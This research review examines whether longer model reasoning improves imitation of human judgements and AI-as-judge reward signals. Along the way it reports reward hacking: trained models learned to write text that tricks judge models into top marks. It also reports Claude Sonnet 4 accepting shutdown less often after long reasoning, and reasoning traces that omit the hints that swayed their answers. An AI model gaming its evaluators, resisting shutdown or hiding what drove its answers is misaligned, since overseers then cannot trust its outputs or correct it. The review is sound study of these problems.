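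These percentages describe only what makes one combination of model and text differ from another. If all the reasoning texts brought the models equally close to people, the text would account for none of the variation even though it had helped. The result shows that it made little difference whose reasoning a model read, and that the models kept much of their own way of distributing the remaining probability.

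The researchers also cut each chain of thought into ten parts and had the models answer after every part. On the same dataset, the text accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy halfway through, 38 per cent after eight parts, 65 per cent after nine and almost all of it at the end. Chains of thought usually finish by stating a conclusion, and the models adopt it. Notes that end "on balance, reject" would likewise lead a copy of a reviewer to reject, even if the preceding four pages were evenly balanced. A developer could try to preserve the balance by having the copy end its notes with the strength of each side instead of a verdict, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

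### Surveys and choices on a larger scale

All these studies concern a few kinds of question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, from opinion surveys in Africa and Latin America to moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each of the 45 models had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. In its simplest form, the score is

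$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where P is the real set of shares, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every answer the same share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other.

For the proposal that 70 per cent of reviewers would reject, a guess of 50 per cent is wrong by 0.2 and scores 0. A prediction of 60 per cent halves the error and scores 50. The majority vote of 11 copies rejects the proposal 92 per cent of the time, so it is wrong by 0.22 and scores −10, which makes it less accurate than guessing 50 per cent. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula fails when people split evenly.

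The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The researchers tested extra reasoning on four models and found almost no effect:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none and 4,000 tokens | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1, none and chain of thought | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek V3, none and chain of thought | 32.89 | 33.16 |

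The average changes are small, but scores on individual tasks changed more, in both directions. With reasoning, Claude's score rose from 5.5 to 15.8 on choices between gambles but fell from −38.2 to −56.7 on one of the two sets of moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought makes a model deliberate more rationally than people do on most such questions. That would explain the fall on moral dilemmas better than the rise on gambles, where one might expect too much calculation to lower the score most. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may give different results.

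Scores on SimBench rose steadily with model size. They also correlated strongly with scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), but much less with scores on competition mathematics (0.48). Knowing a lot about people and the world may therefore help a model predict people more than skill at reasoning through long problems does, though these correlations come from only eight models.

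SimBench also shows when assistant training makes models worse at reproducing the variety in people's answers. The researchers sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an equal share for every answer. Where people agreed, assistants scored up to 40 points higher than their base models. This advantage shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two answers. The proposal that seven in ten reviewers would reject is at 0.88, so by this measure an assistant would probably predict the split among those reviewers less accurately than its base model.

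Over all the questions, the larger assistants still beat their base models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 as an assistant. But in Binz and colleagues' experiments, the base version of the same model predicted people best of all. The two studies used different tasks. Binz and colleagues show a model one participant's whole session and score its guess at the next response, so a base model can pick up that person's habits as it reads. Hu and colleagues describe a group and ask for percentages, which an assistant can write down directly. They read a base model's percentages from its probabilities for the next word. A base model may be better at imitating a person whose record it can read, and an assistant better at answering questions about a population.

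Reasoning might help more with predicting populations than with predicting one person. Considering a country's history and recent elections can improve an estimate of how its people feel about immigration, but it doesn't reproduce what one participant was thinking.

### People who answered quickly as the standard

As with the British grant scores, a model whose answers move further from the recorded ones when it reasons may be imitating people less accurately, or it may be getting closer to what they would conclude with more time. These studies can't show which, because none of them compares a model's answers with those of the same people before and after careful thought.

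Suppose 70 per cent of reviewers reject a proposal after a quick reading. A model predicts 68 per cent when it answers at once and 50 per cent after ten pages of reasoning, so its error against the quick verdicts rises from 2 points to 20. Suppose the foundation then gives the same reviewers an afternoon each, and only 45 per cent still reject. Measured against these slower verdicts, the reasoning reduces the error from 23 points to 5. If 70 per cent still reject after the afternoon, the reasoning made the imitation worse. The quick verdicts alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the error measured against them is the same in both.

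How plausible each reading is depends on the question. The question of a game's payoff under perfect play has a right answer, and many of the novices would probably have moved towards it if they had spent an hour trying out moves. GPT-5's departure from their answers could therefore be partly the intended improvement. That explanation is weaker for labelling a hateful post. Two people from different backgrounds may each think about the post for an afternoon and still disagree as much as before, so a model that predicts everyone would follow the guidelines alike has probably lost a real difference between them. In the repeated games, a player who retaliates might regret it on reflection or might stand by it as a matter of self-respect, and only the player could say which.

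A better experiment would record each person's quick answer and considered answer to the same questions. It would need a comparison group that answers quickly both times, because people change some of their answers even without further thought. The researchers would then examine the changes as well as the final answers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the shares of people who reject a proposal before and after careful thought, and m₀ and m₁ the shares the model predicts before and after long reasoning. If reasoning changes the model's predictions in the same way that time to think changes people's answers, m₁ − m₀ should be large and positive for proposals where h₁ − h₀ is large and positive, and close to zero where people kept their views.

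Even then, as in the proposed test of reviewers who study a new specialism, the model might have learned only how people in general change their minds. Its predictions on proposals where careful reviewers' judgements diverge would show whether it had learned more.

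## Experiments on judging in place of people

Developers want to predict people's verdicts because they use those verdicts to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. People are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model make the comparisons. Errors in such a judge matter more than errors in a simulated survey, because the model in training learns whatever the judge rewards.

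### How a verdict becomes a training signal

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human feedback with feedback from a model (RLAIF). The judge, Google's PaLM 2, read a post and two summaries of it. The researchers first asked it to explain which summary was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and asked for a "1" or a "2". They measured its preference by the probability it gave each numeral. Because models often favour a candidate for its position, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A summary that received 0.7 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second would be labelled 0.6.

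A reward model can train on these labels as it would on people's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a reply with the probability that a model does, so any bias in the model can distort the training. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version the judge rates each reply y to a prompt x from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is its average rating,

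$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The method worked well by the standards of the time. People compared summaries with those of a baseline model trained only on example summaries. They preferred the summaries of a model trained further on AI feedback 71 per cent of the time, and those of a model trained further on human feedback 73 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

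Reasoning contributed little to this success. The table shows how often the judge chose the same reply as the human raters, in per cent.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short instructions, chain of thought | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, chain of thought | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

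Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so a difference of one point is hard to distinguish from chance. Sampling several chains of thought and averaging their verdicts made agreement worse. The judge's size mattered far more. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 62.7 per cent of the time and the largest 78.0 per cent. People agreed with one another 73 to 77 per cent of the time on the same kind of data, but the researchers tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was confident, which are probably easier.

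### Reward models that write before they score

PaLM 2 had no special training as a judge, while an ordinary reward model is trained to judge but outputs only a number. *Think Twice* (2025) traces how researchers combined the two approaches, first in reward models that write a short critique before scoring and then in models that reason at length. DeepSeek-GRM, for example, writes its own criteria for each case before applying them.

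*RM-R1* (2025) describes one such model. Given two replies in a conversation, the model writes a rubric suited to the request and compares the replies against it. Given a mathematics or programming problem, it first solves the problem itself. It learned first by imitating high-quality chains of reasoning and then from rewards for correct verdicts. Its average score on three benchmarks for reward models was up to 4.9 per cent higher than those of much larger models, including GPT-4o.

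*J1* (2025) reports that a judge trained by reinforcement learning to think before giving a verdict outperformed both OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained on far more data. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that rewards alone could teach a judge to reason, without examples of reasoning to copy. The judge's verdicts improved both when it reasoned for longer and when it judged the same case several times.

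These results show that trained reasoning judges match the benchmarks' labels well. They don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. They also don't show whether the judges reason like the people who wrote the labels, since RM-R1's rubric for a reply may contain criteria that no rater used.

### Right answers and matters of taste

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same Qwen3 models with it switched on and off. They tested three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks where the model picks the better of two replies. Reasoning clearly improved judgements on mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made judgements worse, while using many more tokens.

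Reasoning didn't help the judge on questions of factual knowledge, even though these have right answers. Zhang and colleagues' examples suggest that the judge also needs intermediate steps to check. When the better reply was obvious, reasoning added nothing. In other cases it introduced considerations irrelevant to the request, which led the judge to the wrong verdict. A copy of a grant reviewer could make the same mistake if it filled five pages with criteria that the reviewer doesn't apply.

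Zhang and colleagues propose training a router to select the comparisons worth the extra computation. This saves money, but the router learns from labelled comparisons, so on questions of value somebody would first have to decide whose verdicts count as correct.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) seems at first to strongly support reasoning for judgements of taste. The paper collected 1,800 pairs of machine-written stories, poems, speeches and other texts, and removed pairs that differed much in length or contained obvious errors. Annotators with eight hours' training scored the texts for creativity and style. Reward models that output only a score chose the text the annotators preferred 52.7 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing. One version of RM-R1, which reasons before choosing, reached 81.8 per cent in English.

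The other results are much less impressive. A second RM-R1 model of the same size, which also reasons, scored 56.8 per cent in English. A larger one scored 62.5, about the same as the best model that only outputs a score (62.6). The average for these score-only models is also doubtful, because two of them have almost identical results in every English genre, which suggests a copying error. Reasoning gave no advantage among general-purpose judges. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent in English at its high reasoning setting, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 68.7. The success of one RM-R1 model must therefore depend on something besides its reasoning, perhaps its base model or training data.

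In *LitBench* (2025), another test of creative writing, adding chains of thought made trained reward models less accurate. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that models that only output a score did best overall on long texts, while models that write text did better on mathematical reasoning. The effect of asking for an explanation may also depend on the form of the verdict. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), it lowered a judge model's agreement with human raters from 0.63 to 0.56 on a graded scale, but only from 0.93 to 0.92 on yes-or-no questions.

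Reasoning therefore helps a judge most when the judge can check a proof or a program, which is also when a developer least needs a substitute for human judgement. The evidence on whether reasoning helps with questions of taste is mixed and mostly negative, though these tests, like those on survey answers, only compare the judge's answers with recorded verdicts.

### Whether reasoning removes a bias or defends it

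Raters might disown some of their preferences, such as a liking for long replies or for replies that agree with them. The standard instructions for *JudgeLRM* (2025), another judge trained by reinforcement learning, are to reason step by step and avoid bias from order, length or style. But giving a judge these instructions isn't evidence that the bias has gone, and a judge biased towards long replies can easily write that the longer one is more thorough.

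The available evidence concerns consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their verdicts with the same judges answering immediately. Most were less consistent without the explanation, though on difficult pairs a few of the strongest were equally consistent or slightly more so. Testing for consistency can reveal some biases, such as favouring the first reply, because the verdict changes when the order does, but it misses a judge that always prefers the longer reply.

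Model judges can also share a preference that people don't. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. Human readers' preferences varied from person to person, but the model judges chose the reasoning model's story 98.3 per cent of the time. They tended to score stories with shorter sentences higher, so style may explain part of this preference. The same judging method had agreed well with people on earlier, weaker stories, so a judge that agrees with people on one generation of models may not agree with them on the next.

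Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas, a task close to grant review. They gave exactly the same verdict 82 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for pairs of human annotators. Most of the human disagreements involved ties rather than opposite preferences, but a funder who used both models would still get much less than two independent opinions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot replies, a majority vote of eight untrained judges predicted people's preferences less well than one small judge trained on those preferences.

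No study seems to have directly measured whether reasoning weakens a judge's preference for replies that are longer or that agree with the user. A researcher could easily test this by padding a reply with sentences that repeat its earlier points, or by keeping the reply the same and changing the opinion that the user had expressed. If padding raises the score by 0.8 when the judge answers at once and by 0.2 when it reasons first, reasoning has removed most of the bias. If the increase stays at 0.8 and the judge now praises the reply's thoroughness, reasoning has only added a justification for the bias. People would need to take the same test, because an accurate imitation of a reviewer who prefers long proposals should prefer them too.

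### Hurried raters, experts and people with more time

A judge's agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Even when the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the two groups reached different verdicts in 23.6 per cent of cases and chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent.

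Jha then tested three openly available model judges, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. On comparisons where the judge kept its verdict when the order changed, one Qwen model agreed with the crowd's majority 53.8 per cent of the time and with the experts' 46.9 per cent. The gaps for the other two models were 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On the main measure, which Jha had chosen in advance, the gaps were only 2.2 to 4.3 points. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but couldn't check this.

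If that explanation is right, a judge starts closer to ordinary raters than to experts, and reasoning would have to move its judgements away from those of the people it learned from. Jha didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it does. It's also uncertain how well the experts' choices indicate better judgement, because the two experts on a comparison disagreed half the time.

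Other comparisons with experts are more favourable to the judges:

- *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) took the 20 essays on which a model and crowdworkers disagreed most about how much empathy the writer showed. Three researchers, who didn't know which rating was which, preferred the model's in 18 cases. They were co-authors of the study, and 20 essays chosen for extreme disagreement say little about ordinary ones.
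- *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared model judges with clinically trained experts on replies meant to give emotional support. Agreement with the experts' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On whether a reply endorsed the user's view, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40. The study warns against concluding that the models did better than the experts, because an average of two ratings is less noisy than either one.
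- In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked 50 answers to law exams. For each expert in turn, the researchers checked whether that expert or a group of model judges came closer to the average of the other two. The models won all three contests, though combining several models also reduces noise in a way that one expert can't.

Specialists can be as hurried as anyone else, but *JudgmentBench* (2026) encouraged its raters, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, to spend up to 20 minutes on each evaluation. It didn't also ask them for two-minute verdicts on the same documents, so it doesn't show what the extra time changed.

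There also seems to be no study that varies both how long people take and how long the judge reasons. As in the experiment proposed for survey answers, each rater would give a quick verdict and a considered one, and the judge would answer both at once and after long reasoning. Let A(m, h) be the agreement between version m of the judge and version h of the raters. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[A(\text{long},\text{slow})-A(\text{short},\text{slow})\big]-\big[A(\text{long},\text{quick})-A(\text{short},\text{quick})\big]$$

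Suppose reasoning lowers agreement with the quick verdicts from 70 to 68 per cent but raises agreement with the considered ones from 66 to 74 per cent. The difference between the two changes is 8 − (−2) = 10 points, which favours the view that reasoning approximates reflection.

A positive result could also arise because considered verdicts contain fewer careless slips, which would make any improvement in the judge easier to detect. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether a model comes closer to an expert's verdict than a non-expert person does. A researcher could adapt this test to check whether the judge comes closer to a rater's considered verdict than the same rater's quick verdict did. If it doesn't, the developer would do better to use the quick verdicts.

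### Learning from a few careful verdicts

Considered verdicts are too expensive to collect for every reply in a training run. Ye and Benton studied how much a small number of them could improve training. In their method, a language model trains against a cheap judge until the model's outputs stop improving by an expert's standard. The expert then comments on a fresh sample of outputs, the judge learns from the comments, and training continues. They tested this on short stories and on plans for AI alignment experiments, using a stronger language model as the expert.

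The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, where the maximum came from having the expert score every output. With the judge's original instructions, training achieved 8 per cent of the possible improvement on stories and 39 per cent on plans. Giving the judge better instructions or examples raised the figure for stories to about 35 per cent but did not raise it for plans. Training the judge on the expert's written assessments achieved about 80 per cent on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of the possible improvement on plans with a tenth as many.

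The written comments seem to have been essential. When the judge was trained only on the expert's scores, the model's outputs were getting worse by the expert's standard within 200 training steps of each update, while the judge's scores kept rising. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on an equal number of full assessments. However, the judge trained only on scores also gave its verdicts without writing anything first, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning from comments from the benefit of reasoning before the verdict.

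Ye and Benton explain why a judge can work at first and then fail. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

where η is the size of the step, R is the expert's score for an output, and A is how far the judge rates that output above the model's other attempts at the same task. As long as the two tend to rise together, training on the judge's verdicts also pleases the expert. But training changes what the model writes, and on the new outputs the judge and the expert may no longer agree.

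This is promising for a developer who wants to use considered human verdicts, but the "few" verdicts needed still number in the thousands. The successful run on experiment plans that used the fewest expert assessments started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. The first 3,000 would take people 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each, or several years of one person's working time at an afternoon each. A model acting as the expert also probably gives more uniform verdicts than a group of human reviewers would. The method can extend a reviewer's considered judgement to many more cases, but the reviewer has to supply that judgement first. The experiments don't show that a judge trained on hasty verdicts would reach considered ones by reasoning.

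### Whether a reasoning judge is harder to mislead

A model in training will exploit any gap between what its judge rewards and what people want. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether having the judge reason closes the gap. They treated the verdicts of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to reproduce them, some with reasoning and some without. They then used each judge to train language models and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

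Longer reasoning made the judges more accurate. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its verdict reached an agreement of 79.9 with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect. With about 200 tokens it reached 86.0, and with about 980 it reached 89.3. But agreement on a fixed test did not predict what happened in training:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
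|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Became very high |

The 4B judge had almost the same agreement as the 8B judge that learned from rewards alone, but only the 4B judge led to high scores, because it had learned from the larger model's chains of thought. This supports the idea that recorded deliberation contains information that verdicts leave out, at least when one model copies another. However, scoring every attempt with a reasoning judge took at least as much computation as training the model itself.

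When Liu and colleagues read the highly scored outputs, they found that the models had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that got the judges to give it top marks. The trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it, and on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. On a popular creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred one small model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

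Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made the small judges resistant to tricks that gpt-oss-120b would have detected, but left them vulnerable to tricks it would have missed. A copy that learned to reason from a grant reviewer's notes would probably inherit the reviewer's blind spots in the same way. The reviewer would see at once that a proposal had no research plan, but whether the copy detected this would depend on how well it had learned the things a reviewer finds too obvious to write down.

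## When longer reasoning goes wrong

Longer reasoning can lead an imitation of a person to use details that the person would ignore. A grant reviewer who reads that a laboratory owns 47 freezers will normally pass over the detail without recording that they did so. An imitation of the reviewer that has five pages of reasoning to fill may find a use for it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which extra reasoning makes answers worse in this way, and found several.

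### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

In the researchers' simplest questions, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two, but each question also includes up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities. The researchers tested nine reasoning models from 2025 in two ways. In the first, they asked for a set amount of reasoning and compared average accuracy at each amount. In the second, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

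With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. Its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer, and to about 80 per cent when the irrelevant text was code. With five irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek R1 got 70 per cent of its shortest answers right and 30 per cent of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less. The written reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant figures.

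o3 had a different weakness. One question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. o3 did better on such questions when more irrelevant text hid the resemblance to a famous puzzle, which suggests that the familiar wording had triggered a memorised solution.

In a task closer to a reviewer's job, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely prevented this. A developer could similarly prevent such a shift in a copy of a reviewer by showing it some of the reviewer's past verdicts, but these would also keep it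 close to the hasty standards that the extra reasoning was meant to improve on.

A commenter on *inverse scaling in test time compute*, the researchers' online summary, objected that confusion may cause both the length and the errors. Suppose a model gets confused in one attempt out of five, and confused attempts are always wrong and always longer than the others. The shortest of five answers is then almost always right, while the longest is right only if none of the five attempts was confused, which happens 0.8⁵ or 33 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls steeply with length even though the extra words did no harm. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar explanation from s1's developers, who suggested that answers are short when the model starts on the right path and long when it tries to recover from a bad start.

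This objection is strong against the ranked answers, which include R1's fall from 70 to 30 per cent. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. But the objection doesn't explain Opus 4's results in that test, because each average there covers all the questions, whether or not the model got confused. So extra reasoning probably causes some errors, though R1's fall, the most dramatic result, is the least reliable evidence of this.

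Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared longer and shorter answers to the same hard science questions and found about the same accuracy. What changed was how consistent the errors were. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs, and measure

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

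If the squared bias falls from 3 to 1 while the variance rises from 1 to 3, the total error stays at 4, but incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, rises from 25 to 75 per cent. In tests, incoherence was substantially higher in longer answers. If the same is true of a copied reviewer, a funder who runs a long deliberation once may get a verdict that the next run would reverse. Combining several runs reduced incoherence in those tests, so taking a vote across runs would help here.

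Gema and colleagues also asked the models about their own preferences. In one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers when it reasoned briefly and 47 per cent when it reasoned at length. o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72 to 76 per cent, and R1 hardly moved. Sonnet 4's shift was the clearest trend in 15 sets of questions, most of which showed little or no effect, so it is weak evidence that long reasoning makes models in general want to survive. But it shows that a developer can change a model's stated preference by choosing how long it reasons, and because the questions have no correct answers, they give no way to tell which length is right.

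### Whether newer models still do this

The strongest models of 2026 usually do better on hard tasks with right answers when they reason for longer. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested four models on 125 interactive CAPTCHAs at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6 per cent at the lowest level and 74.4 per cent at the highest. GPT-6 Astra improved from 67.2 to 83.2 per cent and GPT-6 Sol from 28.8 to 52.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly changed and never passed 33.6 per cent. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models also improved steeply with more effort, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not.

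*TuringSpace* suggests that stronger models are better at reasoning longer on the tasks that need it. Astra wrote 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote at most 1.07 times as much. But Sonnet 5.5 spread its reasoning as evenly as Gemini and still gained the most from extra effort, so this can't fully explain why some models gain more than others.

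A larger reasoning budget doesn't always lead to more reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 12.7 points, but that an eightfold increase in the budget added at most 2.1 points for any of four model families. At a medium setting, the models used only 7 to 20 per cent of their budget. When a larger budget doesn't improve accuracy, the reason may just be that the model reasoned no longer than before.

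McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that much more inference compute helped models on hard mathematics, expert questions and computer security. The models could submit answers repeatedly and the researchers plotted cumulative scores, so the results would hardly show a model abandoning a correct answer after more reasoning. The researchers limited each stretch of reasoning to 16,000 tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks at that length.

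Other tests from 2026 still find harm:

- *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) had six smaller, openly available models answer at successive points in their reasoning. Final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Some of this gap must be chance, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.
- In Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, adding a misleading passage written to resemble the question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on eleven tests from 77.8 to 48.0. Longer answers to distracting prompts were less accurate, though confusion could again explain both.
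- *BrainBench* (2026) tested everyday common sense. Extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant, but hurt on some trick questions and simple physics where the first answer was right.
- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. Long deliberation went with failure, and limiting the reasoning reduced the problem.

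None of these repeats the fruit questions on the newest models, so we don't know whether those models share Opus 4's particular weakness. The theory-of-mind result matters most for a copy of a person, since predicting a reviewer's verdict also requires working out what someone else thinks. Cutting the reasoning short helped there, so the evidence of harm doesn't rest only on comparing long answers with short ones.

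### Judgements that suffer from being put into words

People sometimes judge worse when they put their reasoning into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of the time, with and without a chain of thought, on six tasks where psychologists had found this effect. The chain of thought clearly made the models worse on only three of the six.

| Task | Effect of a chain of thought on models | Example |
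|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letters fit a hidden grammar | Worse in seven of eight models | GPT-4o: 87.5 to 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Worse in all six models | GPT-4o: 64.0 to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower in all three models | GPT-4o: 2.9 to 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a logical contradiction | Mixed | GPT-4o: 53.2 to 93.9% |
| Judging when tilted cups will spill | No clear change | GPT-4o: 38 to 40% |
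| Choosing among apartments | Mostly better | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 50 to 62% |

The task with exceptions shows how reasoning can do harm. A model had to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of them, and each vehicle had a unique number plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it soon matched plates to labels and got all ten right. When it reasoned first, it looked for a general rule and still got only about eight right after 15 rounds. Firmly telling it to match the plates removed the difference, so it could do the task, but its reasoning led it to the wrong method. Psychologists had found that people who explain their answers also look for simple rules and learn the exceptions more slowly.

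Liu and colleagues think performance on the first three tasks suffers because of limits of language that people and models share. For example, it is hard to describe a face well enough to tell it from similar ones. The other three tasks depend on limits that people and models don't share. The people who missed the logical contradictions had no training in logic, but models have read a great deal of it. Words can disrupt people's ability to imagine tilting a cup, but the models had no such ability. The apartment task overloaded people's memory by showing them 48 facts for four seconds each, but a model can reread every fact. That human result is also doubtful, because Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) failed to reproduce it in a large replication.

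Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where they expected reasoning to hurt performance. In a comparison with 378 earlier results, none of 100,000 random samples showed as large an average loss as their tasks did. We can therefore infer little from these losses about how often reasoning hurts in general.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler studied judgements closer to a reviewer's in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings when they simply tasted the jams, and 0.11 when they also analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't fully know what causes their preferences, so when asked for reasons, they think of ones that are easy to put into words and adjust their preferences to fit.

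Agreement with experts measures only competence, and a student might reasonably prefer a jam that experts dislike. But a later experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that thinking about reasons made choices worse by the students' own standards. Students who gave reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who had not given reasons.

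A reviewer's sense that a project will work may come from reading hundreds of earlier proposals and be hard to explain. A reviewer who wrote five pages of reasons would focus on what is easy to write about, such as sample size and local scope. A model imitating the reviewer that lost the overall impression by reasoning at length might accurately predict what the reviewer would say after writing those pages. But that might not be the reviewer's idealised judgement, which could depend on rereading the proposal, seeing the laboratory or sleeping on it. A longer chain of thought only gives the model more time to put thoughts into words.

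### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A developer who treats a chain of thought as the copy's deliberation has to assume that it led to the verdict. Researchers test this assumption by adding a hint to a question, such as a statement that the user favours answer C. If the model then switches its answer to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

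Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 openly available models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was a user's opinion, models acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

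The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three classifiers applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about the user's opinion, two of them agreed little more than chance would predict. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A funder who sees only the copy's finished report may therefore miss an influence recorded in its notes.

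A model's written reasoning can leave out one influence on its answer and still help produce that answer. Young cites experiments that cut off a model's reasoning or inserted mistakes in it, which changed the answer a great deal on some tasks and little on others. A model usually needs its written steps for a long calculation. Multiple-choice questions with a hint are close to the worst case, because the model can take the answer from the hint and then write reasons for it. A grant verdict is more like these questions than like a calculation, since almost any proposal has enough strengths and weaknesses to support either verdict.

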